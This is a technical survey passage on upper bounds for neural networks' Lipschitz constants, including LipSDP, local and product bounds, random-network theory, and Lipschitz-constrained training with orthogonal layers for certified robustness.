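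The algorithm computes the neuron's value at the centre of the ball, then adds and subtracts this bound times the radius. The resulting range gives the slope limits, which the algorithm uses to choose the layer's multipliers before moving to the next layer. For network A at (1, −1) with radius 0.5, Γ1 = diag(4, 1), so the two neurons have Lipschitz bounds of 2 and 1. Their ranges are 2 ± 1 and −1 ± 0.5. Neither range contains zero, and the final bound of 2 is exact.

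(The slope limits have to be right for the bound to be valid. The formula printed for tanh is wrong when the range contains zero: between −1 and 2 it gives a largest slope of 0.42, although the slope of tanh at zero is 1.)

The algorithm has three versions. Acc solves a small semidefinite program with a separate multiplier for each neuron, Fast uses one multiplier per layer, and CF uses a closed-form formula. CF loses some of the local information because it replaces every positive lower limit on a neuron's slope with zero. It therefore treats a ReLU that is always on as if its slope could be anywhere from 0 to 1, so only neurons that are always off tighten the bound. The exception is a layer in which every neuron is either always on or always off, which the algorithm merges with the next layer into a single linear map.

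Fixed neurons can also cause numerical problems in the semidefinite versions. Once a fixed neuron's multiplier is large enough, raising it further doesn't affect the optimum, so a solver may return an enormous value. Xu and Sivaranjani therefore optimise the multipliers of the other neurons first, then set those of the fixed neurons to a moderately large value. If the solver's answer still violates the constraint, they use one of the simpler versions instead.

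Narrower slope ranges provably never loosen the bound from the full semidefinite program, but how much they tighten it varies widely. On small random ReLU networks with five inputs and a ball of radius 1, Acc was usually about as tight as the global LipSDP-Neuron bound. On large random networks with ELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, Acc's bound was more than 10^7 times smaller in one case with 40 layers of 100 neurons, and more than 10^9 times smaller in another with 60 layers of 120.

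These factors compare a local bound with a global one, so they don't measure the error of LipSDP. The true global constant may itself be much larger than the local one. The LipSDP bound is also a product of bounds for ten-layer parts of the network, because solving the full program took too long.

A further experiment shrinks the ball around one input of a random network with 30 layers of 128 neurons and leaky ReLU activations, whose slope is 0.01 for negative values. The product bound is 3.07 × 10^10, and the norm of the Jacobian at the centre is 0.0015. Acc's bound drops sharply at a radius of 1/25 and Fast's at 1/125, and both approach the norm at the centre as the ball shrinks further. Xu and Sivaranjani call the bounds essentially optimal there. This is expected, because once the ball is too small for any neuron to switch between slopes, the network is linear in the ball and its Jacobian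 norm is the exact local constant. The harder cases are the intermediate radii, where the Jacobian at the centre doesn't measure how loose the bound is.

The useful radius for certification is usually one of these intermediate ones. Xu and Sivaranjani trained an MNIST classifier with three hidden layers of 128 neurons and a penalty on its Jacobian, then used Fast to compute local bounds for 20 images at eight radii between 1/256 and 1/2. The certified radius for each run is the smaller of the radius used for the local bound and the one given by the margin formula. On average, the certified radius was 6.14 times the one from the product bound of 236.4. Some of this improvement comes from the semidefinite method and would remain with a global bound, so the figure overstates the benefit of limiting the region.

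### Removing fixed neurons and testing for exactness

Ebihara and colleagues, who use copositive constraints for their local bound, extend the idea of fixed neurons by building a smaller network that gives the same outputs within the ball. This is simple with one hidden layer. Neurons that are always off in the ball contribute nothing and can be removed. Those that are always on act together as a linear map, so they can be replaced by one direct connection from input to output, given by the product of their weights. Only the neurons that can switch remain, which makes the semidefinite program smaller. The reduction is useful because the original program is too large to solve for networks with hundreds of ReLUs.

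They also have a test that can prove a computed bound exact. It uses the dual of their semidefinite program, a maximisation problem over matrices that stand in for v·vᵀ, where v would list the perturbation and the resulting values in the network. If the optimal matrix has rank one, it equals v·vᵀ for some v. One can then read the perturbation from v, run the network on it and check that the output moves as far as the bound allows. They used this check to show that their result for a network with six neurons is exact.

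LipSDP's solution for network A has the same structure. A step along the diagonal, Δx = (1, 1)/√2, changes the neurons' outputs by s = (√2, 1/√2) when both are on. The squared change in the network's output is then 8, which equals the optimal ρ. For the three neurons at 120°, no single vector reaches the LipSDP bound of 1.061, so the optimal matrix must have a higher rank.

An exact bound can still fail the test. If two perturbations are equally bad, a solver may return a mixture of both, which has rank two.

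## Where the slack enters between the true constant and the certificate

For any network and any ball around one of its inputs, the quantities that the different methods compute come in the same order:

local constant ≤ global constant ≤ free-slope maximum ≤ LipSDP-Neuron or SeqLip ≤ product bound.

LipSDP-Neuron and SeqLip (here, the version with an exhaustive search) share a place because either bound can be the smaller. Each step to the right discards some information about the network, usually to save computation.

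| Step | What it ignores | What recovers it |
|---|---|---|
| Local to global constant | where the input lies | Local-LipSDP, ECLipsE-Gen-Local, or LipMIP on small networks |
| Global constant to free-slope maximum | a single input determines all the slopes | LipMIP on small networks; splitting the inputs into regions |
| Free-slope maximum to LipSDP-Neuron | each neuron's own inequality, since only a weighted sum of them has to hold | exhaustive search over slopes; the complete set of ReLU constraints |
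| Free-slope maximum to SeqLip | the vector that leaves one pair of layers is the one that enters the next | one semidefinite program for the whole network |
| LipSDP-Neuron or SeqLip to product bound | the directions that each matrix stretches | LipSDP-Neuron or SeqLip |

With one hidden layer, LipSDP-Neuron is at most 1.25 times the free-slope maximum, and GeoLIP has a similar guarantee for the maximum norm. No such limit applies to the ratio of the free-slope maximum to the global constant.

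That step adds no slack for some trained networks. On the MNIST network with 16 hidden neurons that Wang and colleagues used to test GeoLIP, the true constant and the free-slope maximum are both 175.2. The product bound is 578.5, but GeoLIP's bound is less than 6% too high, so most of the product bound's excess comes from ignoring directions. In other networks, all of the slack enters at that step, and a network with two neurons shows why.

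### Network B

Network B has one input, two ReLU neurons and no biases:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

The network f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) has a true constant of 1, because only the first neuron is on for positive x and only the second for negative x, and f(x) = x in both cases. Its weight matrices are the column (1, −1) and the row [1, −1], each with norm √2, so the product bound is 2. The derivative is d1 + d2, where d1 and d2 are the slopes of the two neurons. If each slope can vary freely between 0 and 1, the maximum is also 2. SeqLip and LipSDP lie between this free-slope maximum and the product bound, so they also return 2.

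All four numbers agree, but each is twice the true constant. A small gap between the product bound and an SDP bound therefore doesn't show that either is accurate.

These methods can't do better on network B because they don't use the biases. Suppose both neurons have the bias b:

f(x) = ReLU(x + b) − ReLU(−x + b).

With b = 1, both neurons are on whenever x is between −1 and 1, and the slope there is 2. A method that uses only the weights must give a bound that also holds for this network, so it can't return less than 2.

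The same reasoning applies to every ReLU network, because one can choose the biases layer by layer so that the input x = 0 produces any on/off pattern, including the one that attains the free-slope maximum. The free-slope maximum is therefore the largest true constant that any biases could give with the same weights, and so the smallest bound that any method using only the weights could prove. Wang and colleagues, who call this maximum the formal global Lipschitz constant, note that finding the true constant requires information about the biases.

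Network B is a borderline case, since any positive b, however small, raises the constant to 2. LipMIP also returns 2 for network B, because of the kinks at x = 0. With b = −1 the network is no longer borderline, but the bounds that ignore biases remain at 2. At most one neuron is on at any input, so the true constant is 1, which LipMIP finds.

A network with one hidden layer avoids this loss if its neurons' weight vectors are linearly independent. W1·x + b1 can then take any value, so every on/off pattern occurs for some input and the free-slope maximum equals the true constant. Network A satisfies this condition, but network B doesn't because its neurons share a single input.

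An MNIST network with 784 inputs and 16 hidden neurons almost certainly satisfies this condition, which explains why its true constant equals the free-slope maximum. The GeoLIP network with 256 hidden neurons probably does too. The gap between its sampled value and GeoLIP's bound would then come from incomplete sampling and the relaxation, not from impossible patterns. But the condition doesn't cover a second hidden layer, because that layer's inputs are ReLU outputs and can't be negative.

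Stacking copies of network B multiplies the error. If each copy's output is the next copy's input, the matrix between two activation layers has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and its norm is 2. With ℓ hidden layers the product bound is

√2 · 2^(ℓ−1) · √2 = 2^ℓ.

Setting every slope to 1 also gives 2^ℓ, so SeqLip and LipSDP return the same bound. For ten hidden layers the bound is 1,024, although the network computes the identity function.

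Splitting the inputs at zero solves the problem, as it does for 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Two local computations, one on each side of zero, then prove a global constant of 1, however many copies there are. Networks with many inputs have no such simple split, and the number of regions can grow exponentially.

### The "naive lower bound"

Fazlyab and colleagues judge how tight LipSDP is by comparing it with ‖Wℓ···W0‖, the norm of the product of all the weight matrices. They call this the naive lower bound on the Lipschitz constant and credit it to Combettes and Pesquet and to Scaman and Virmaux. It is the norm the Jacobian would have if every activation slope were 1.

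This norm is a lower bound on the free-slope maximum, because setting all slopes to 1 is one of the permitted combinations. It is also a lower bound on the true constant if some input turns on every neuron, as (1, 1) does in network A. This doesn't hold in general, since for network B the norm is 2, twice the true constant.

The norm can also be far too small. The table compares it with the other two quantities on five small networks. The last network comes from *Upper and Lower Bounds for the Lipschitz Constant of Random Neural Networks* (Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues, 2023).

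| Network | All slopes 1 | True constant | Free-slope maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 2.83 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| Network B | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the absolute value | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU(−ReLU(x)), which is always 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1) + ReLU(2·x1 − x2) | 1 | 1.41 | 2.83 |

With one hidden layer, the error in one direction is limited. Geuchen and colleagues prove that the true constant is then at least half of ‖W2·W1‖. Let v be the direction that W2·W1 stretches most, and move along it far enough in both directions. Far ahead, the neurons whose inputs increase along v are on and those whose inputs decrease are off. Far behind, it is the other way round. Neurons whose inputs don't change along v contribute nothing to the slope in that direction. The slopes at the two ends therefore add up to W2·W1·v, and at least one of them must be half as long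 as this vector or longer. Network B shows that the factor of two can't be improved. (Geuchen and colleagues state the result for a single output, but the argument also works for several.)

There is no such guarantee with two hidden layers. For example, ReLU(−ReLU(x)) has a true constant of zero, although the product of its weights has norm 1.

This matters for the claim that LipSDP is nearly exact. Fazlyab and colleagues compared methods on MNIST networks with five hidden layers and concluded that the true constants were very close to the naive lower bound. If LipSDP-Neuron is close to ‖Wℓ···W0‖, the relaxation loses little on these networks, because the free-slope maximum lies between the two. But the true constant may still be far below both, and Geuchen and colleagues' factor of two doesn't apply to networks with five hidden layers.

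A similar claim about LipSDP-Network has even less support. Fazlyab and colleagues report that its bounds almost coincide with the naive lower bound, ‖Wℓ···W0‖. But this version couples neurons with a false inequality, so its results can be too small. The inequality can lower them as far as the naive lower bound but no further, because if every slope is 1, each neuron's output changes by exactly as much as its input, and both sides of every coupling inequality are zero.

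In Pauli and colleagues' counterexample with two tanh neurons, the product of the weights is zero and LipSDP-Network accepts any positive bound. Agreement with the naive lower bound can result from this error, so it is not evidence of accuracy.

The networks in the 2019 experiments may have had Lipschitz constants close to their LipSDP bounds. Computing Jacobian norms at the test images would have given a lower bound on each constant and could have confirmed that they were close.

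### The loss grows with depth in random networks

Bounds also lose accuracy with depth on networks with random weights, which are a less artificial example than stacked copies of network B. *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke et al., 2025) determines the true constant of such networks up to a fixed factor. The networks have d inputs, L hidden layers of N ReLU neurons each, and one output. The weights are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and variance 2/N in the hidden layers and 1 in the output layer. This is a variant of He initialisation, which is common for ReLU networks.

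Without biases, and if N is at least a certain multiple of d·L⁶·ln(eL), the Euclidean Lipschitz constant is with high probability of order

√(d·ln(eL)).

Here e is Euler's number, so ln(eL) is 1 + ln L. The constant hardly depends on depth, since going from one hidden layer to 100 multiplies the formula by only about 2.4.

A typical input turns on about half of the neurons in each layer. With all neurons on, a layer would roughly double the squared length of a typical vector. Turning off half of them cancels this doubling, so the length stays about the same from layer to layer.

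Dirksen and colleagues also show that the gradient at any single non-zero input has a length of order √d. Up to constants, the network is therefore only √ln(eL) times steeper at its steepest input than at a typical one. To bound the maximum gradient length from above, they fix the hidden layers and treat the output weights as random. The maximum then depends on how many clearly different gradients the hidden layers can produce, and this number is small enough because nearby inputs share almost all of their on/off states. For the lower bound, they find about e^(d·ln(eL)) inputs at which the network's slopes in a fixed direction differ substantially from one another.

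The upper bounds grow much faster. The growth rates below follow from the initialisation for large N and hold only up to constants. They are not part of the theorem.

- A square N × N matrix with these weights has a spectral norm of about 2√2 ≈ 2.83. The first matrix contributes about √2 if N is much larger than d, and the last about √N. The product bound is therefore about √2·2.83^(L−1)·√N, and grows by a factor of 2.83 with each hidden layer.
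- If every slope is 1, each square matrix multiplies the length of a vector that is independent of it by about √2. Starting from the output weights and working back to the inputs gives ‖WL···W0‖ ≈ √d·2^(L/2), so this value grows by √2 ≈ 1.41 with each hidden layer.

LipSDP can't go below the value with all slopes equal to 1. The table shows how the formulas diverge.

| Hidden layers | True constant ÷ √d | All slopes 1 ÷ √d | Product bound ÷ √N |
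|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 5.7 | 91 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 32 | 16,384 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 1,024 | 5.4 × 10^8 |

The second column omits a factor that the theorem doesn't specify but that stays within fixed limits at every depth. Apart from that factor, LipSDP overestimates the constant at least 18-fold with ten hidden layers and about 500-fold with 20. A better solver wouldn't help, because the slack comes from slope combinations that no input produces.

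The same figures weaken the case for the naive lower bound. Geuchen and colleagues left open whether the true constant of a deep random network is usually at least a fixed fraction of ‖WL···W0‖. For wide networks without biases, Dirksen and colleagues' theorem implies that the fraction must shrink exponentially with depth.

Width adds to the loss, because in a wide network some activation patterns give a larger slope than the one with every neuron on. Suppose every neuron is on except in the last hidden layer, where only those that contribute positively to the output stay on. Their contributions no longer cancel, and the law of large numbers gives a slope of about √N·2^(L/2)/π. The factor 1/π is the same one as in the analysis of SeqLip with random directions. This slope exceeds the value with all neurons on when N is greater than roughly 10·d.

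Even with only one hidden layer, the free-slope maximum therefore grows with the width, whereas Geuchen and colleagues prove that the true constant of such a network stays of order √d at any width. With 100 inputs and 10,000 hidden neurons, the gradient at a typical input has length about 10, but the free-slope maximum is at least about 45.

Random biases make little difference. For a fixed symmetric bias distribution with a bounded density and thin enough tails, Dirksen and colleagues prove an upper bound of order √d·(√L + √ln N). Some choice of biases always makes the network attain the free-slope maximum, but random biases are very unlikely to.

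Theoretical bounds have also been loose. Geuchen and colleagues' earlier upper bound for deep random networks contains the factor (2√2)^L because their proof bounds the effect of the hidden layers by the product of their norms. Dirksen and colleagues removed this exponential factor by accounting for which neurons real inputs activate.

The norm also determines how useful sampling is. In the Euclidean norm, almost any input gives a good estimate of a wide random network's constant. In the 1-norm, the constant is the largest partial derivative over all inputs, which is of order √(d·ln(eL)). At a fixed input, the largest partial derivative is only of order √ln d. For 784-dimensional inputs and one hidden layer, the first formula is about 11 times the second, so random sampling would miss most of the true constant. In the maximum norm, the constant is of order d·√ln(eL). This is √d times the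 Euclidean constant, so converting between these two norms loses only a constant factor here.

These results apply only to extremely wide networks before training. With ten hidden layers, the theorem requires N to be at least 3.3 million times d. The upper bound on the true constant, the half that matters for looseness, requires N to be at least about 109,000 times d. No network in the LipSDP experiments is close to either width. The theorem therefore explains how the slack can grow exponentially with depth, but doesn't predict its size in a trained network.

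### From the constant to the certified radius

Even with the exact global constant, the certified radius is usually smaller than the real safe distance. The margin formula assumes that the scores change at the maximum rate, in the most harmful direction, all the way from the input to the point where the class changes. Each of these assumptions can be far too pessimistic.

The network may be steep only in a direction that doesn't affect the decision. Take two class scores,

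10·x2 + x1 and 10·x2 − x1.

Moving along x2 raises both scores equally, so it never changes the class. But the scores change fastest in this direction, so it sets the Lipschitz constant of the score vector at 10√2 ≈ 14.1. At the input (1, 0) the margin is 2, so the certified radius is 2/(√2·10√2) = 0.1, although the class changes only when x1 becomes negative, at a distance of 1. Bounding the difference of the two scores directly closes this gap. The difference is 2·x1, so its constant is 2 and the certified radius is exactly 1.

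*Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* uses such pairwise bounds in training and penalises the Lipschitz constant along vulnerable directions. It lists the computation they require for very deep networks or many classes among its limitations. With 1,000 classes there are 499,500 pairs, although certifying a single prediction needs only 999 of them. The paper also notes that its global constants can be conservative as bounds on the margin.

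A local constant helps if the steepest place is far from the input, but not if the network is steep at the input itself and flattens out on the way to the decision boundary. For example, let

f(x) = x + 9·ReLU(x − 1),

with the decision "f above 0". The slope is 10 for x above 1 and 1 below it. At x = 1.1 the output is 2, and every ball around this input, however small, has a local constant of 10. The certified radius is therefore 0.2, but the decision changes only at x = 0, which is 1.1 away. The steep part covers just the first 0.1 of that distance. A method that bounds the output over the ball, instead of its slope, avoids the loss. Here f is at least x everywhere, which certifies the full distance of 1.1.

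### Can a global constant certify large perturbations?

Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018) argue in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* that a single constant for the whole input space can still give strong guarantees in principle, and that the weakness lies in the methods for bounding it.

If examples of different classes in a two-class data set are always more than c apart, one can construct a classifier whose output is 1 at every positive example and −1 at every negative one, and moves towards zero at the rate 2/c as the distance from the example increases. Its Lipschitz constant is 2/c and its output at each example is 1 away from the threshold at zero, so the constant certifies a radius of c/2 around every example. No classifier could guarantee a much larger radius for both of two examples of different classes that are only slightly more than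 c apart.

For 95% of MNIST images, the nearest image of another class is at least 4.06 away in the Euclidean norm. For CIFAR-10 the figure is 4.58. A classifier with a small enough global Lipschitz constant could therefore certify radii of 2.03 and 2.29 for these images, far larger than any method had certified at the time. The proof that such a classifier exists constructs a function that memorises the examples, and Huster and colleagues expect this function to do poorly on new ones. The proof does not show whether a network can learn a useful one.

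Huster and colleagues criticize the product bound because keeping it small limits which functions a network can represent. The absolute value has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Written as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), it has a product bound of 2, and they prove that no ReLU network representing it has a smaller product bound in the maximum norm. Their proof adds up the sizes of all the changes in a function's slope along a line, plus the absolute slopes at the two ends. For the absolute value, the slope changes by 2 and the ends contribute 1 each, for a total of 4. This total can be at most twice the network's product bound, so the bound must be at least 2.

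(They extend the result to the Euclidean norm by claiming that a matrix's spectral norm never exceeds its norm for the maximum norm. This is false for the column (1, 1), whose norms are √2 and 1.)

With one input and one hidden layer, a short calculation covers the Euclidean norm and the free-slope maximum as well. The network is a sum of terms ci·ReLU(ai·x + bi), plus a constant, and its slope changes by ci·|ai| where neuron i switches. A zigzag that alternates between slopes of 1 and −1 changes slope by 2 at each turn, so with m turns the sum of all |ci·ai| is at least 2m. The product bound is at least this sum, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The free-slope maximum is at least half of it, because one can turn on only the neurons with positive ci·ai or only those with negative ci·ai. For a zigzag with ten turns, the true constant is 1, but the LipSDP bound is at least 10 and the product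 bound is at least 20.

Penalising a network's bound during training therefore penalises every turn in its output, even if no turn makes the function steeper. Huster and colleagues saw signs of this when they trained a network with 500 hidden neurons on MNIST and penalised its product bound. A moderate penalty increased the certified region, but a stronger one reduced accuracy on unperturbed images and eventually stopped improving the certificates. Extra layers helped only slightly in the Euclidean norm. The certificates were about as weak on the training images as on new ones, which suggests that the networks were too restricted to fit the data rather than overfitted.

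They also tried penalising the SDP bound of Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, which relaxes the free-slope maximum in the maximum norm. This gave better certificates at similar accuracy. Along one line through the input space, the resulting network changed slope more than any network with the same product bound could, so part of the gain may have come from functions that the product bound rules out. But Huster and colleagues point out that this bound is also loose when two neurons are never on together, as in network B, and becomes arbitrarily bad for oscillating functions.

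They conclude by calling for "universal Lipschitz networks", a family that could represent any function with a given Lipschitz constant and have a tight bound. Activations that sort their inputs partly achieve this. One of them, MaxMin, can represent the absolute value using only the weight matrices (1, −1)/√2 and [1, −1]/√2. Both have norm 1, so the product bound is 1. Subtracting 1 from the result and taking the absolute value again gives a zigzag with three turns, and the product bound is still 1.

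## How loose the bounds are on ordinary networks and on networks trained against them

Nobody knows the true Lipschitz constant of a large image classifier, so researchers compare the upper bound with a lower bound found by sampling inputs. The ratio of the two is the largest factor by which the upper bound could overestimate the true constant. The actual overestimate may be much smaller, because sampling can miss the inputs where the network's output changes fastest.

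A function with one input shows how badly sampling can fail:

f(x) = ReLU(10^6·(x − 0.5)) − ReLU(10^6·(x − 0.5) − 1).

Suppose a network's output rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0.5 and x = 0.500001 and is flat everywhere else. Its Lipschitz constant is 10^6 and its product bound is 2·10^6, only twice as large. But there is a 99.9% chance that a thousand random inputs between 0 and 1 will all miss the steep part. The lower bound computed from the gradients at those inputs is then zero, and the ratio of the product bound to this lower bound is infinite.

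### Ordinary image classifiers

In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) compared the product bound, which is an upper bound, with a lower bound, the largest Jacobian norm at the training inputs. They did this on networks trained without any control of the Lipschitz constant. For ResNet50, a 50-layer classifier, they used 200,000 ImageNet images and averaged over three training runs. The bounds differed by about 40 orders of magnitude, and the upper bound was around 10^27 even before training. A gap of 10^40 requires a factor of only about 6.3 per layer if spread evenly over 50 layers.

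The lower bound also takes a lot of computation. Each Jacobian has 1,000 rows and 150,528 columns, and computing one for each of ImageNet's 1.2 million training images would take almost as long as training the network.

Khromov and Singh tested whether the sampled values were far too low by searching for inputs where the network was steeper, using ResNet18, a smaller network of the same type. They computed the Jacobian norm at a million weighted averages of the 1,000 images with the largest norms. The results were higher than on the whole training set, but by less than a factor of two. Adversarially perturbed CIFAR-10 images also raised the lower bound only slightly.

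They also trained a small ReLU classifier with two inputs, few enough for a dense search. The data formed three overlapping clusters in a 10-by-10 square, and training continued until the network classified every point correctly. The largest norm at a training point was 135.8, which is 6% below the 144.2 found by searching a million points in the square. The product bound was 389.1, or 2.7 times the value from the dense search. The network was steepest near its decision boundary, where some of the training points also lay.

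Khromov and Singh conclude that the sampled value is much closer than the product bound to the "effective" Lipschitz constant, meaning the steepest slope on and near the data. This is plausible, but it doesn't show how large the global constant is. Weighted averages of images are a narrow class of inputs, and a million points cover almost none of a space with 150,528 dimensions. A certificate has to hold for every input in a ball, including unnatural ones. The gap of 40 orders of magnitude is also specific to the product bound, and a semidefinite program might close a large part of it.

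Training doesn't necessarily make the ratio worse. In fully connected networks trained on MNIST1D, a small dataset of one-dimensional signals, both bounds grew during training:

| Neurons per hidden layer | Growth of sampled bound | Growth of product bound |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 63-fold | 66-fold |
| 65,536 | 40-fold | 10-fold |

The difference between the bounds grew, which Khromov and Singh describe as the bounds drifting apart, but the ratio between them barely changed in the narrower network and fell by a factor of four in the wider one.

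In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-100, both bounds rose with width until the network could just fit the training data, then fell as it became wider. Khromov and Singh suggest that this built-in smoothing may be one reason few people outside certain specialised areas control the Lipschitz constant explicitly. But the smoothing is far too weak to make the product bound useful for certification.

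### Transformers

For a vision transformer, Khromov and Singh could report only sampled values, because standard self-attention has no finite global Lipschitz constant. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025), Newhouse, Hess and colleagues changed the attention and residual connections so that every component has a finite constant, and removed the usual normalisation layers. They bounded the whole network by adding and multiplying the constants of its components, much as AutoLip does.

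To keep this bound small, they limited the norms of the weight matrices throughout training. The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, turned out to matter. Muon produces updates whose spectral norm is at most the learning rate η. If weight decay first shrinks a matrix of norm w by the factor 1 − λη, its norm after the update is at most

w·(1 − λη) + η.

Under Muon, a matrix whose norm starts at or below 1/λ stays within that limit. AdamW, the more common optimiser, does not guarantee this. In 2,400 training runs on small networks, Muon reached lower losses with smaller Lipschitz bounds than AdamW did.

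Newhouse and colleagues also developed a "spectral soft cap", which applies x − αx³ and then x + αx³ to every singular value. The cubic terms nearly cancel for small singular values, so the cap mostly affects large ones. With α = 0.1, it lowers a singular value of 1 to 0.973 but changes a singular value of 0.1 by less than 0.000001.

The table gives their results for language models. Accuracy is the share of next tokens that the model predicts correctly.

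| Transformer | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million parameters, Shakespeare | below 2 | 60% |
| 145 million parameters, internet text | below 10 | 21.2% |
| 145 million parameters, internet text | 10^264 | 39.4% |
| Ordinary model, internet text | none | 39.4% |

(These bounds measure inputs and outputs by the root mean square of their entries. To get the Euclidean bound, multiply by the square root of the number of outputs divided by the number of inputs.)

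A bound of 10^264 is useless as a guarantee, but the network may be much less sensitive than that. Its largest activation on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. Newhouse and colleagues take this as a sign that the network operates far from the worst case, though small activations don't rule out steep slopes. A sampled Jacobian norm would be a more direct check, since it would at least limit how loose the bound can be.

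Their experiment with a simple ReLU network on CIFAR-10 is more encouraging, because constraining the network greatly reduced its bound with little effect on accuracy. The bound was 7,618.8 for the ordinarily trained network and 15.2 for the constrained one, though both reached only a modest accuracy of about 45%. With 3,072 inputs and ten outputs, these correspond to Euclidean bounds of about 435 and 0.87. The constrained network was also more accurate under strong attacks.

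### How training can remove slack

A network's bound can fall even if the function it computes stays the same. Network A is ReLU(2·x1) + 2·ReLU(x2), with a true constant of 2.83 and a product bound of 4.47. Since ReLU(2·x1) = 2·ReLU(x1), we can also write it as

f(x) = 2·ReLU(x1) + 2·ReLU(x2).

The weight matrices are now the identity and [2, 2], with norms 1 and 2.83, so the product bound is exact. Ordinary training does not particularly favour this version, but training that penalises the product bound does.

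Slack from impossible slope combinations is harder to remove. Network B computes f(x) = x with a bound of 2. No ReLU network with one hidden layer can compute this function on the whole line with a smaller LipSDP bound, because the free-slope maximum is at least the sum of the function's slopes at the far left and far right, which is 1 + 1 = 2. But a trained network only has to fit the data. If all inputs are above −10, ReLU(x + 10) − 10 gives the same outputs with a bound of 1.

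### Putting the bound into the training problem

The most direct approach is to include the bound in the loss that training minimises. GloRo networks, which Leino and colleagues introduced in 2021, add a term that uses the bound to enlarge the margin between the correct class and the next-highest-scoring class. A later method, EMMA, adjusts the scores of all the wrong classes before computing the loss. For example, if L is the current bound and ε the desired radius, one can add √2·L·ε to every wrong score. The correct class then still has the highest score only if the certified radius exceeds ε. Doubling all the scores doesn't help, because it doubles both the margin and the bound, so training has to increase the margin relative to the bound. LiResNet, a residual network trained with EMMA, is one of the main baselines for newer designs.

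These methods use the product bound, with norms from the power method. Pauli and colleagues instead tried to train against LipSDP. LipSDP's condition contains products of the weights and the multipliers, so it isn't convex when both can change. They therefore fixed the multipliers, usually at the values LipSDP gives for a normally trained network. A Schur complement then makes the condition linear in the weights and in L².

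The training algorithm, ADMM, keeps two copies of the weights. Gradient steps reduce the loss on the first copy while a penalty keeps it close to the second. A semidefinite program then moves the second copy towards the first, subject to the Lipschitz condition, and a third step updates the penalty to push the two closer together. Training can either penalise the bound or fix it at a chosen value. If it is fixed, the second copy satisfies the bound throughout training, but the first may not until the two agree.

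Fixing the multipliers can exclude good networks. For network A, the optimal multipliers are 2 and 8. Exchanging its inputs gives 2·ReLU(x1) + ReLU(2·x2), which has the same true Lipschitz constant. But if the multipliers stay at 2 and 8, no value of ρ satisfies the LipSDP condition for the new network, because the first neuron's multiplier is too small for its output weight. Training with these multipliers could therefore never reach the new network.

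The ADMM scheme also has to solve a semidefinite program in every iteration, so it doesn't scale to large networks. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) addresses both problems. It first changes variables so that the condition is jointly convex in the multipliers and the transformed weights. But the equation linking the transformed weights to the original ones is still not convex, and the computation grows with the cube of the number of neurons.

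For larger networks, they split the condition into one constraint per layer:

τk·I − Wkᵀ·Wk ⪰ 0.

The smallest τk that satisfies this is ‖Wk‖², as ul Abdeen and colleagues point out, so multiplying the layers' bounds gives the product bound again. To save memory, they also project the constraints onto random low-dimensional subspaces. A constraint can hold on a subspace and fail outside it, so certifying the finished network still requires the full norms.

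*Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks*, by Yin and Lesage-Landry (2026), addresses the lack of convergence guarantees in the case of networks with one hidden layer and a single output. It fixes the output weights, the multipliers and the set of training examples for which each neuron is on. With these fixed, each ReLU's output on the training data is linear in its weights, and the squared error and the LipSDP condition are both convex. A solver can then find the best network within these restrictions. The starting network also satisfies them, so the new network's loss plus Lipschitz penalty can't be higher than the starting network's.

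### Orthogonal layers

Many recent designs avoid large norms by using orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. All the singular values of these matrices are 1, so the network's product bound is 1 at any depth. Luo and colleagues prove that rectangular matrices with orthonormal rows or columns also have a Lipschitz constant of 1. However, those with more columns than rows must shrink some vectors.

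The activations also have to preserve lengths. In a chain of square orthogonal matrices and MaxMin activations, which only reorder values, the Jacobian is orthogonal at every smooth point. Its norm is therefore 1, so the product bound is exact.

The product bound can become loose again where the width changes. If one layer multiplies a single input by the column (1, 1)/√2 and the next applies the row [1, −1]/√2, both have norm 1, so the product bound is 1, but the product of the two matrices is zero. Image classifiers usually expand the pixels into many channels and later reduce them to a few scores, so the bound for the whole network can still be too large.

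The main difficulty is to keep a matrix orthogonal while training changes it. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, train an unrestricted matrix V, with more rows than columns, and use the weight matrix

W = I − 2V·(VᵀV)⁻¹·Vᵀ.

The matrix V·(VᵀV)⁻¹·Vᵀ projects a vector onto the space spanned by the columns of V. W reverses that part of the vector and leaves the rest alone, so the vector's length stays the same. For V = (1, 1), W sends (x1, x2) to (−x2, −x1). For a convolution, the same formula applies at each spatial frequency after a Fourier transform. Lai and colleagues call this a block reflector orthogonal (BRO) layer and their network BRONet.

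A single BRO layer can't represent every orthogonal matrix, because its weight matrix W is always symmetric. The older Cayley transform can't produce orthogonal matrices with eigenvalue −1, which include every BRO matrix.

Some other constructions are only approximately orthogonal. Lai and colleagues cite earlier work in which truncating an infinite series produced layers with Lipschitz constants above 1. They also found that LOT, which uses Newton's method, could fail to produce an orthogonal matrix even after 50 iterations. Such errors compound with depth. If each of 32 layers has a norm of 1.004 instead of 1, the product of the norms is 1.14, and a certificate that assumes a product of 1 is invalid.

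*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) stores the orthogonal matrix itself and multiplies it by a small rotation at each training step. An exact rotation requires a matrix exponential, which is slow to compute, but the steps are so small that a few terms of its series are usually enough. Once per pass through the training data, the algorithm replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one so the errors don't accumulate.

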